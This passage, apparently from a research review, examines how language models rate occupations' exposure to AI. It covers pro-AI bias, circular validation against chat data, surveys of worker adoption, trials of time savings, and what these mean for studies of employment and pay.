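A bias in favour of AI as a subject would be more serious. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) had eleven models estimate salaries for 2,004 American jobs. Half the jobs were AI-related, and the two halves were matched by occupation, state, industry and seniority-based pay level. Compared with official records, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0 percent for the AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others. In a second test, changing only the job title from an ordinary one to its AI-related match raised the predicted salary by 10 percent, whereas the AI jobs paid 2.7 percent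 more in the records.

Part of this gap may be real. The records give the prevailing wage, an official going rate for that type of job in that place, and an employer may pay an AI specialist more than that. A third test avoids this problem by using the number of degrees and other credentials that American colleges awarded. The models overestimated these numbers by about 28 percent more for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes.

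All eleven models erred in the same direction in both the salary and the credential tests, which is how a shared error behaves in the equation above. Averaging the models' answers makes the result steadier but doesn't reduce this bias. The researchers could detect the bias only because official records existed for salaries and credentials, and no such record exists for an occupation's exposure to AI.

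These results make a shared upward error in exposure ratings more plausible, but they don't demonstrate one. A model could overestimate what AI specialists earn, perhaps from training on text about the best-paid ones, and still rate accurately whether a chatbot can speed up payroll work.

A narrower concern is that a model may favour its maker's own products. A test modelled on the job-title experiment could name OpenAI's model in the prompt in one run and Anthropic's in another, with everything else unchanged. Henseke and colleagues did not try this swap. Their results suggest that company ties have little influence on how models rate work in general, since the company behind the model accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in the ratings.

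They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build a second index from an international survey with different questions, and compared it with the British rankings from each of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's British ranking predicted the new index worst, and the three Gemini models together did no better than the six from other companies. If a model's ratings mainly matched its own earlier ratings and those of related models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's British ranking should have predicted the new index best.

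### What the models have read

A model can also be wrong about AI because it has learned what people commonly write about AI. Its training text probably includes exposure studies, news reports about them, and the advice columns that followed. It might rate paralegals as highly exposed based on an analysis of their tasks, or because that claim appears often in its training text.

GPT-4's training data can't have included the results of *GPTs are GPTs* when it supplied the labels for that study, though it may have included the older rankings. The nine models that Henseke and colleagues used all came out in 2024 or later, so their training data may include those results. The models don't repeat every ranking they may have been trained on, since the resulting index correlates negatively with Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. But a model could have learned from newer articles that AI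 had reversed the older ranking.

Newer models' training data could also include descriptions of how people use AI. Their ratings might then reflect which tasks workers already use a chatbot for rather than which tasks a chatbot could speed up. Henseke and colleagues tested for this by comparing newer and older models from the same company.

Average exposure does not rise consistently from one model version to the next, as it should if reports of growing AI use simply raised the models' ratings. The average fell from 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.38 and then 0.29 with later versions. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35.

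The second part of the test concerns particular tasks. The researchers compared six pairs of model versions, each with an older and a newer model that had rated the same cells. For each pair, they checked whether cells where people use AI a lot got higher ratings from the newer model than the older model's ratings would predict. As a comparison, they ran the test backwards, predicting older ratings from newer ones, where this kind of feedback is impossible.

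When use was measured by workers' own reports, none of the six model pairs showed significant drift, and the average was close to zero (−0.003 interquartile ranges of exposure). One pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did show significant drift when use was measured by the share of conversations with Claude. Between these two models, exposure ratings rose by 0.170 interquartile ranges more for tasks whose share of Claude conversations was one interquartile range higher. The p-value was 0.039 after correcting for twelve comparisons, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

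This is mildly reassuring. It rules out a large, general drift towards tasks already in use, but smaller effects could have gone undetected, because successive versions correlate at about 0.9 and leave little change to explain. The one significant result is also ambiguous. People take tasks to Claude partly because it is good at them, so a newer model's estimates would move in the same direction whether they had become more accurate or had merely been influenced by text about usage. The test also detects only changes between versions, so it would miss an error that was already in the oldest model's estimates and persisted in the newer ones.

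### Giving the raters evidence

One response is to make the model read evidence before it rates a task. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue that models without evidence tend to overestimate time savings. In their larger follow-up, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, seven models gave an average score of 0.465 from the task and rubric alone. The average was 0.311 when they also received up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, a description of the working conditions, and instructions to split the task into steps and judge it by the step that takes up most of the time.

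The models got all of this material together, so it isn't clear that the evidence caused the drop. The instruction about the slowest step might have lowered the scores by itself, since it stops a model from calling a task exposed just because AI could speed up some minor part. The lower score also isn't necessarily more accurate. The first paper points out that scores without evidence far exceed actual use of Claude, but the second acknowledges that such a gap means little, because people will always use one company's product for less than AI could do.

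The passages could also bring back the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers collected the abstracts by searching for work on AI, employment and occupations, which includes exposure studies. The news articles may be promotional, and they cover office work better than manual work. Still, readers can see which passages a model received, whereas nobody can trace a rating from memory to the texts behind it.

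The first paper reports that judges preferred the rating with evidence in over 72 percent of the cases where the two ratings differed. Two of those judges were language models, so this part of the check is circular in the same way as the ratings, although human annotators also preferred the rating with evidence. For the follow-up, the researchers ran similar comparisons but did not use them as evidence, because they had selected the items and had no independent human labels to show which rating was correct.

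### Checks that share the scores' assumptions

The most direct case of a circular check involves data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Mouchel and colleagues set out how the company calculates its measure of Claude use for task $i$:

$$\text{use}_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{observations}_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times a_i$$

Each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher when Claude does the work than when it assists. The middle term is a problem because it depends on $\beta_i$, GPT-4's 2023 score for the task. If GPT-4 labelled a task E0, its measured use is zero even if thousands of people do it with Claude every day.

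Researchers who compare the 2023 scores with this measure therefore can't find tasks that GPT-4 wrongly dismissed. A rater that corrected such a mistake would look worse, because the task would have a high score but appear to have no use. Removing the middle term would solve this problem, but many published comparisons can't be redone without the underlying counts.

Mouchel and colleagues added a circular step of their own when they fitted one version of their index to this measure. Only 7.6 percent of tasks had any measured use, and a zero might mean that AI can't help or that few people have tried it. They therefore gave a zero less weight when their own models had rated the task as more exposed. If the models' average rating was 0.8, for instance, a zero had a weight of 0.2. They call this a "deliberate circularity" and also publish a version that doesn't use Anthropic's data.

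Henseke and colleagues used a different Anthropic dataset, which sorts conversations with Claude into 630 clusters such as drafting professional e-mails. They had a Gemini model match these clusters to the 44 British work activities. Because Gemini models were also among the raters, the researchers repeated the matching with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a company with no model on the panel, and with a program that only measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The association between exposure and Claude traffic was 0.511 with Gemini's matching, 0.577 with DeepSeek's and 0.388 with the similarity measure. The similarity measure lowered the original association by about a quarter, so at most that share depended on having a language model do the matching. Some of the drop may only mean that text similarity is a cruder method.

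Surveys of workers avoid language models, but not shared beliefs. Suppose workers report AI use $A = A^* + e$, where $A^*$ is their actual use and $e$ is an error in the reporting. If averaging has removed the differences between raters, the index is $G^* + b$, and its covariance with reported use is

$$\operatorname{cov}(G^* + b,\; A^* + e) = \operatorname{cov}(G^*, A^*) + \operatorname{cov}(b, A^*) + \operatorname{cov}(G^*, e) + \operatorname{cov}(b, e)$$

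The first term is the relationship the researchers want to measure, and the last is the one that worries Henseke and colleagues. If the media often discuss AI as a problem-solving tool, models may overrate problem solving, and workers may be quicker to describe their problem-solving software as AI, whereas someone whose e-mail program automatically corrects their grammar might not report any AI use. Both errors would then be positive for the same activities, and the index would look more accurate than it is.

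If shared talk about AI explains much of the association, the index should be worse at predicting answers to questions about software that don't mention AI. In the British survey, the same difference in exposure went with a probability 23 points higher of reporting AI software, 18 points higher for software that simplifies complex mental tasks, and 24 points higher for information-sharing technology. The association therefore doesn't depend on the questions mentioning AI. But the questions are about different technologies, so comparing them can't show how much the word "AI" contributed. The results could also mean that the index partly measures how much people work with computers.

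### Scores from companies that sell AI

Three of the four researchers behind *GPTs are GPTs* listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and the hired annotators had previously reviewed model outputs for the company. Lund and colleagues trace how academics, AI companies and governments have since built on the paper's exposure scores. These critics work at Cohere Labs, part of another company that develops language models, so they also have a commercial interest.

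High exposure estimates suggest a large market for a company that sells AI, but they can also alarm workers and invite regulation, so it isn't clear which result the company would want. It might prefer a measure on which AI saves a lot of time but replaces few people. The 2023 definition of exposure doesn't distinguish between saving time and replacing workers.

Mouchel and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built their index using models anyone can download. It gives some idea of whether the OpenAI-led scores were unusually high. The table compares the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 on GPT-4's 2023 labels with the number on the version of the index that uses evidence but no Anthropic data.

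| Weight on exposure through added software | GPT-4, 2023 | Seven models with evidence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The 2023 labels give a lower count than the newer models' labels when added software gets half weight or less, but at a weight of 0.75 their count is already much higher (61.5 million against 46.0 million). They show more exposure only through software that didn't exist yet, with 41 percent of tasks in that category, compared with 12 to 24 percent for the newer models. A company that hoped to sell such software, or to supply the models behind it, might well be optimistic about what it could do. But the smaller category in the newer labels doesn't prove that the earlier raters exaggerated, because the newer rubric describes a system that can browse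 the web and use office programs, so some tasks that needed added software in 2023 no longer do.

A replication like this can test the labels more easily than the question. Mouchel and colleagues kept the 50 percent time saving and the half weight, both chosen by a mostly OpenAI team, so that they could compare their results with the 2023 scores. The table shows how much depends on the half weight, and evidence about AI's abilities cannot establish that a half is the right weight.

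## How the scores compare with actual use and measured performance

*GPTs are GPTs* labels a task as exposed if a worker with a language model could do it in half the time at equal quality. More ratings can't settle whether those labels are correct, so researchers have also asked workers whether they use AI, counted chatbot conversations, and measured how fast or how well the work gets done. Surveys and conversation records show where people use AI, which is only indirect evidence of how much time it could save. Performance tests check the labels more directly but cover far fewer tasks.

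### What American workers report

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each respondent named an occupation and saw the ten O\*NET work activities that matter most in it. Respondents ticked the activities they perform, 4.7 on average, and those for which they regularly use generative AI. The adoption rate for each activity is the share of workers performing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

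*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short St. Louis Fed summary by the same researchers, reports that the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but it is rare for everyone in an occupation to use it. Fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate above 50 percent, and none exceeds 70 percent.

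The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each exposure score accounts for. A score that predicted adoption perfectly would account for 100 percent.

| Exposure score | Between occupations | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4's labels, 2023) | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Beta (GPT-4's labels, 2023) | 40% | 34% |
| Zeta (GPT-4's labels, 2023) | 50% | 44% |
| Ability-based scores (Felten and colleagues, 2021) | 53% | – |
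| Patent-based scores (Webb, 2020) | 23% | – |
| Machine learning rubric (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018) | 0.6% | – |

Alpha, which counts only the tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself, barely predicts where people use AI. This fits the earlier finding that people and GPT-4 gave the E1 label mostly to different tasks. Alpha may also predict use poorly because much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 now exists, and workers use it for tasks labelled E2.

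The scores that Felten and colleagues built in 2021 from crowd workers' answers are slightly better than any of GPT-4's at identifying which occupations use AI more. Much of what both sets of scores measure is probably the difference between desk work and manual work.

Sampling error explains little of the remaining variation. Occupations' adoption rates in one round of the survey correlate at about 0.8 with their rates in another. The formula for averaging raters gives the average of four rounds a reliability of about 0.95, at least for occupations with enough respondents to compare. A perfect predictor could therefore account for about 95 percent of the variation between occupations, compared with 53 percent for the best exposure score.

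The scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. Zeta accounts for 8 percent of the variation between workers. Everyone in an occupation has the same score, so zeta can't account for more than occupation does, which is 18 percent. For single tasks, knowing the task accounts for 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Also knowing the worker raises this to 44 percent, because some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for none. Age, education, race and sex explain little of the difference between workers. Bick and colleagues suspect that people learn to use AI on one task and then extend it to others. In their data, users with at least six months' experience use AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, though people who started early may be more enthusiastic about it.

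### What a British survey adds

Henseke and colleagues tested their nine-model index against the answers of British workers in 2023 and 2024. Its AUC for predicting which workers reported using AI software was 0.72. This means that for a randomly chosen worker who reported using it and one who didn't, the index gives the user the higher score 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

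Among workers in the same broad class of occupation, those whose jobs were one interquartile range more exposed, or about 50 places higher on a scale of 100, were 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI. Exposure had no detectable relationship with the use of automated machinery, as we would expect from an index about language models.

People in exposed jobs also use more software of every kind, so the index could simply measure computer work. When the researchers controlled for workers' use of three other workplace technologies, the difference fell from 22.6 to 14.9 points. About a third of the association therefore reflects digital work in general. This adjustment may remove too much, since one of the three was software that simplifies complex mental tasks, and some such software contains AI.

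They then tested whether the index adds anything to older exposure scores. Controlling for five measures from before generative AI barely changed the result, lowering it to 22.0 points. Also controlling for three measures of exposure to generative AI based on people's ratings lowered it to 16.0, and adding GPT-4's 2023 scores lowered it slightly further to 15.4, about two-thirds of the original association.

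That is good evidence that the index contains new information, but some of its advantage could come from workers' descriptions of their jobs rather than from the language models. The rival measures give everyone in an occupation the same score. The British index also uses each worker's account of which activities matter in the job, so it can distinguish an accountant who writes reports all week from one who mostly meets clients.

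Data on use can also help to choose between rubrics. With the same model doing the rating, the original 2023 rubric predicted AI use less well than the newer one (an AUC of 0.685 against 0.725). But time-saving thresholds of 25 and 50 percent predicted use about equally well, even though the 50 percent threshold puts far fewer jobs above a score of 0.5. Surveys of use can therefore test how a rubric ranks jobs, but they provide very little evidence about how high the scores should be.

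The conventional half weight for added software fares similarly. When Henseke and colleagues estimated the weight from the survey answers, they got about a third for their main rater. For six of the nine raters, the margin of error included a half, and changing the weight made almost no difference to the predictions.

The timing of adoption fits the ranking too. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, reported AI use rose from 31 to 47 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs, after adjusting for workers' characteristics, but did not rise in the least exposed fifth. However, workers may share some of the raters' beliefs about AI, which could influence their reports (see the section on circularity).

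### Why low use does not refute a high score

Bick and colleagues describe the decision to use AI with a simple model. Worker $i$ uses AI for task $t$ if

$$g_t > \mu_t + \xi_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gain from using AI, which exposure scores are meant to estimate. The right-hand side represents the barriers to using it. Some belong to the task ($\mu_t$), such as a ban on entering patients' records into a chatbot. Others belong to the worker ($\xi_i$), such as never having learned to write a prompt, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ covers everything else.

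Low use can mean that the gain from AI is small or that the obstacles to using it are large. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, whereas a line fitted through all occupations predicts 61 percent from their zeta score. For receptionists, the figures are 7.6 and 54 percent. The researchers point to privacy rules, fixed procedures and weak incentives, all of which are plausible. But GPT-4's ratings for these jobs may also be too high. Operating communications equipment is one of the tasks with much lower use than predicted, and it's not obvious how a language model would halve the time it takes. The survey doesn't measure the gain, so it can't separate the two explanations.

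*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) has the same problem. It finds that predicted exposure exceeds actual use of Claude in every major occupation group, and interprets this as evidence that AI could save time on far more tasks than people now use it for. That may well be true, but ratings that were too high for all occupations would produce the same gap.

High use doesn't confirm a high score either. By the model above, people use AI for a task when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort. Typing a question into a chatbot takes almost no effort, so even a small gain can be enough. Suppose AI would save 60 percent of the time on medical records but the hospital forbids it, while it would save 5 percent of the time on planning a delivery route and is allowed. The second task could easily have the higher adoption rate, although only the first deserves an E1 label.

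In the survey, 34 percent of workers who position tools or equipment say they use AI for that task, compared with a predicted 9 percent. A chatbot can't move a tool, so they presumably ask it for instructions, which might save a minute or an hour. In the occupation-level figures, the researchers count someone who consults ChatGPT about one regular task the same as a programmer who works with it all day.

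Some of the large differences between predicted and actual adoption are probably noise. Construction equipment operators have an adoption rate of 61 percent, three times the predicted rate. The researchers include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a rate based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Occupations with few respondents are therefore more likely to show the largest differences.

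### What chat records measure

AI companies can observe use directly. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into O\*NET tasks and publishes each task's share. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), a report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory use these data to check the 2023 scores. Tasks with a beta of 0.5 or 1 account for 97 percent of Claude use but, according to Steele and Cruz, about 56 percent of all tasks. People therefore rarely use Claude for tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E0.

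This is useful for finding tasks that a rater wrongly dismissed. It's a fairly easy test to pass, however, because people make requests to a chatbot in words and raters give high scores to work that consists of words. It also can't detect the opposite error, because a task labelled E1 that never appears in the records could be one where AI is useless or one where nobody has tried it. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude authorising drug refills and informing pharmacies, but they consider the 2023 scores correct in treating that task as fully exposed.

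They also propose their own measure, "observed exposure", whose formula appeared in the section on circularity. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent, and 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero.

Observed exposure can't be used to test the 2023 scores because it is partly calculated from them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and exposure, adds that a hybrid score like this isn't independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. The best-known comparison in the report also doesn't measure unused potential very well. According to the 2023 scores, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while observed exposure is 33 percent. Some of that gap comes from the formula, which gives a task only half weight when Claude assists. If people used Claude for all of these tasks but always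 as an assistant, observed exposure could not exceed 50 percent.

Chat records and surveys sometimes disagree. Customer service representatives rank second on observed exposure, and data entry keyers, at 67 percent, are also near the top. Yet only 30 percent of customer service representatives and 27 percent of data entry keyers told Bick and colleagues that they use AI at work, about half of what the zeta scores predict. Both records could be accurate, because Massenkoff and McCrory report that customer service tasks increasingly appear in traffic from companies that have built Claude into their own software. If such software answers a customer directly, no representative has used AI, so a survey of representatives won't record it. Surveys of workers are therefore least informative about work that AI does without them, which is the use of AI that worries people most.

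The British comparison with Claude traffic avoids one of these problems, because it uses raw conversation shares without the 2023 scores. Henseke and colleagues compared activities within each group of occupations and found that the more exposed ones accounted for more conversations, under all nine raters. The association was 0.511 for the full index and 0.468 for direct exposure alone, even though a chatbot's traffic might be expected to match direct exposure better. The test has 1,100 cells, but traffic is known only for the 44 activities, not separately for each occupation, so the result depends on the ordering of only 44 items.

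### How conversations become tasks

There are often millions of chats, too many for people to read, so a language model usually matches each one to an O\*NET task. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, sorts the chats into work activities. It then combines these with measures of how well the AI did and how much of the activity it covered to give each occupation an "applicability" score. Any mistake in the sorting carries over into that score.

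Bick and colleagues compared the results of this sorting for three chatbots with their survey. For each source, the table shows the percentage of AI use that falls under each of four activities. Each activity is the largest in one source.

| Activity | Worker survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Design computer or information systems | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
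| Look up information, on paper or online | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 |
| Direct organizational operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Across all 332 activities, the survey's shares correlate with the chatbots' shares at only 0.10 to 0.34. Correlations between the chatbots are not much higher (0.08 to 0.38). Rank correlations are higher, at 0.35 to 0.69, because a handful of very large activities cause most of the disagreement. The ten largest activities account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat data and 22 percent in the survey.

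The researchers trace much of this to the way O\*NET describes work. Only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations whose task list includes editing, although far more people edit. For most occupations, O\*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. The model that sorts the chats usually has no information about who sent them, so it classifies a request to improve a paragraph as editing. In the researchers' example, an economics professor asks for help with data. Under O\*NET, the chat belongs with researching topics in the professor's field, but a model will probably put it under analysing data to find trends, which isn't on the task list for economics professors.

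Converting tasks into occupations then assigns the use to the wrong people. For example, it counts chatbot use by lawyers and professors working on their own paragraphs as use by editors. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built this way are likely to be inaccurate. Better sorting would not fully solve this problem, because people also use chatbots for work outside their own occupation. TechInformed reports on a study of such use by OpenAI, which suggests that workers with few resources may ask ChatGPT for help they would otherwise get from a colleague or specialist. If a shop owner drafts a lease with ChatGPT, the chat would count as legal work even if it were sorted perfectly by content.

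Using a language model to sort chats into tasks could also make exposure scores look more accurate than they are. A task with a short, generic title about text, such as editing documents, is easy for a language model to rate as exposed. Another model will also assign chats that don't clearly fit any task to this kind of task. High exposure scores and high measured use would then be correlated partly because of the title.

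The survey is also an imperfect standard. Respondents saw only ten activities from their occupation's list, so workers whose list didn't include editing couldn't report using AI for it. Directing an organisation's operations ranks first in the survey partly because 43 percent of workers are in occupations that include it. A manager who uses AI to write e-mails may select that activity because none of the others fits better.

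Even perfectly sorted chats would not give adoption rates. The number of chats about task $t$ is

$$C_t = \omega_t \, a_t \, n_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work, $a_t$ is the adoption rate and $n_t$ is the number of chats it takes to help with the task once. Suppose e-mails make up 20 percent of work, people use AI for half of them, and each takes one chat. Debugging makes up 1 percent of work, people use AI for 80 percent of it, and each bug takes 50 chats. Debugging then produces four times as many chats as e-mail (0.4 against 0.1), although people get help with e-mails more than twelve times as often.

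### Who uses the platform

Chatbot users are also not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of conversations with the consumer version of Claude and 52 percent of business traffic, but 3.4 percent of American employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of the workforce but account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

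In their model, the score that a platform's records give to occupation $o$ is

$$\text{score}_o = \psi_o \times E_o + \eta_o + u_o$$

$E_o$ is the occupation's true exposure. The factor $\psi_o$ is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. It is about 9 for computing jobs on consumer Claude and less than 0.1 for food preparation. The term $\eta$ is the difference between the tasks users bring to the platform and the tasks they do at work, and $u$ is random error. More conversations reduce only the random error, so even a very large number of conversations with programmers would provide little information about cooks' exposure.

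Yin and Ogut ran the same employment analysis with scores from different sources. The estimates were negative with scores from consumer Claude data and positive with scores from business data in the same releases. A researcher's choice of data file can therefore change the sign of the estimate. The positive estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero, so they aren't evidence that AI raises employment.

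The scores also change over time. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking, even though the two rankings correlate at 0.85. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to changes in who uses Claude, since Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in that period. Claude also became much more capable, so some of the change could reflect real changes in what AI can do.

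They propose dividing each score by $\psi_o$ so that every occupation counts according to its employment. This moves statistical assistants down 340 places and customer service representatives up 145, and brings cashiers into the top group. If a score consists only of conversation shares, however, the division cancels the platform's data and leaves only the occupation's share of employment. In the mixed scores it still favours large occupations, although having more workers doesn't mean that AI can do more of the job. The new ranking may help someone find where most of the affected workers are, but it is less suitable for a student comparing two careers.

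No platform-based score in Yin and Ogut's comparison correlates above 0.41 with the AI use that workers report. GPT-4's zeta scores from 2023 correlate at 0.70 with adoption in the later survey by Bick and colleagues. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yin and Ogut used narrower occupational categories, whose survey rates are noisier. Even so, usage records from one platform seem to be a worse guide to who uses AI at work than a language model's estimates from three years earlier.

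### Measured time savings

A randomised trial can measure the gain directly by giving some people the tool, withholding it from others and timing both groups. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) did this with Figma Make, which turns written instructions into designs. Participants with the tool finished 20 percent faster on average across three tasks, and saved 27 and 32 percent of the time on two of them. Average completion rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

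None of these savings reaches the 50 percent that the 2023 rubric requires, so a rater who knew the results would have to label all three tasks E0. Two of the three would count as exposed under the British rubric, which has a threshold of 25 percent. The trial supports the claim that AI speeds up design work, but whether it supports a high exposure score depends on the threshold.

There were also large differences between people, which an average doesn't show. Participants who never use AI at work took an estimated 35 minutes longer over the tasks than those who use it a few times a week. The average for everyone was 46 minutes. The trial didn't assign experience at random, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But raters using the rubric have to imagine a worker with average expertise in the occupation, without being told how well that worker can use AI, which seems to matter a good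 deal.

Steele and Cruz summarise two older studies. In a call centre with about 5,000 workers, suggested replies from an AI system raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent. That cut the time per problem by about 12 percent, whereas halving it would have required a 100 percent increase in problems solved per hour. In the other study, 453 professionals, such as marketers and grant writers, did writing tasks, and some of these professionals used ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers gained most. The rubric has no label for better writing. If a worker spends the time saved on improving the text, the task takes as long as before and counts as unexposed, although AI has changed how the worker does it.

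Time savings across everyday work look smaller still. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a mean saving of 1.9 percent across 156 tasks that at least 30 survey respondents had chosen. Problem-solving and data analysis had the largest saving, 11.8 percent, while ten tasks, mostly involving physical coordination or customer complaints, took longer. The tasks rank roughly as exposure scores would predict, with coding, analysis and drafting at the top, but the savings are far below any rubric's threshold.

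The scores and the survey measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the scores are several times too high. A rater judges what AI could do for a worker who uses it properly, while a survey like this one records what happens in ordinary jobs, with whatever tools and habits people have. The trials come closer to measuring what raters judge, but each tested one tool at one time. Tools have improved since the earlier trials, so those results may understate what AI can do now. But researchers also tend to choose tasks where they expect AI to help, which pushes the results up.

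A direct test of the labels would draw tasks at random from those marked E0, E1 and E2, have workers do them with and without AI, and compare the time taken and the quality of the work. Trials of one tool or one occupation can't replace such a test, but they suggest that a 50 percent time saving was a demanding standard for the tools tested, and that raters need better evidence than a task description before crediting a large share of all tasks with that saving.

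### Tests on real work

Benchmarks of professional work cover more occupations than trials do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. In 2025 the best models were approaching these experts in the quality of their finished work, and their results had been improving roughly linearly over time.

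The Remote Labor Index, also from 2025, tests AI agents on remote work taken from real professional settings. Lund and colleagues report that the agents of the time completed only 2.5 percent of it acceptably. In the same year, someone could therefore have cited one benchmark to show that AI was nearly as good as an expert and the other to show that it could do almost none of the work. Models have since become far more capable, so neither result shows what AI can do today.

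Lund and colleagues value such tests because they record what AI has done instead of what annotators think it could do. That is a real advantage over ratings. Still, both headline results concern AI working alone, and exposure is about the time a person saves. A simple calculation connects the two. Suppose a task takes a worker $T$ hours, and the worker first lets AI try it and spends $r$ hours checking the result. If the result is acceptable with probability $p$, and the worker otherwise starts again from nothing, the expected time is

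$$r + (1-p)\,T$$

Suppose a task takes a worker six hours, checking the AI's output takes one hour, and the worker redoes the task if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 60 percent of the time, the expected time is 3.4 hours, a saving of 43 percent, so the task is E0 (not exposed) under the 2023 rubric. At a success rate of 70 percent, the expected time is 2.8 hours, a saving of 53 percent, and the task is exposed. At 2.5 percent, the worker would need almost seven hours and would be faster without AI.

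A modest improvement in a model can therefore change many labels at once if many tasks are near the threshold. Checking time matters just as much. If checking took three hours instead of one, even a model that never failed would only just halve the time the task takes. O\*NET task descriptions don't mention checking time, and a rater who judges only whether AI could produce a good report will overlook it.

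The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a failed attempt usually has some value. An agent might deliver a website with a broken payment page, which a benchmark would count as a failure but a developer could repair in an hour. A model can therefore save a lot of time even if it scores low on a benchmark of complete projects. It may also save little time despite a high score, if the benchmark includes all the information the model needs in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, and in an ordinary job someone has to spend time gathering that context.

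GDPval also covers only 44 of the roughly one thousand occupations in O\*NET. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* tries to fill the gap with synthetic tests for individual occupations. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations, and seven of the nine correlations were statistically significant. Tests like these could eventually provide a firmer check on exposure ratings than another model's ratings do. They would still have to include the work that is hardest to test in writing, such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a machine sounds wrong, because raters also learn the least about those tasks from a written description.

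## What the choice of rater does to studies of jobs and pay

Economists mostly use exposure scores to study whether employment or pay has changed more in exposed occupations than in others since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The scores determine which occupations count as exposed, so errors in the ratings carry over into the results, though not always in proportion. The choice of language model hardly affects the results of some studies, but determines whether the estimate is positive or negative in others.

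### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Most of these studies use a design called difference-in-differences. A typical version estimates

$$y_{ot} = a_o + c_t + \beta\,(S_o \times \text{post}_t) + e_{ot}$$

where $y_{ot}$ is the logarithm of employment or pay in occupation $o$ at time $t$, $S_o$ is the occupation's exposure score, and $\text{post}_t$ is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before. The term $a_o$ absorbs lasting differences between occupations, such as accountants earning more than cleaners. The term $c_t$ absorbs whatever affects all occupations at once, such as a recession. The coefficient $\beta$ is the additional change after ChatGPT for each unit of exposure.

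$\beta$ measures an effect of AI only if jobs or pay in exposed and unexposed occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the trends were parallel before ChatGPT's release, and often they weren't.

In this design, if a rater scores every occupation 0.1 higher, $c_t$ absorbs the difference and $\beta$ stays the same. Disagreement among language models about the overall level of exposure therefore doesn't by itself affect $\beta$, although it makes counts of "highly exposed" jobs very unreliable.

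### The payroll study

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who use records from the American payroll company ADP. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They match job titles to occupations and sort the occupations into quintiles by GPT-4's 2023 beta scores. The sorting depends only on how the scores rank the occupations.

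The most quoted figure comes from an earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. This control keeps a bad year at a company with many young programmers from looking like an effect of AI.

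The 2026 version leads with a simpler calculation. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three quintiles (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). The earlier headline figure of 16 percent came from a different method, so the shortfall didn't necessarily grow from 16 to 19 percent. By the simpler method, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

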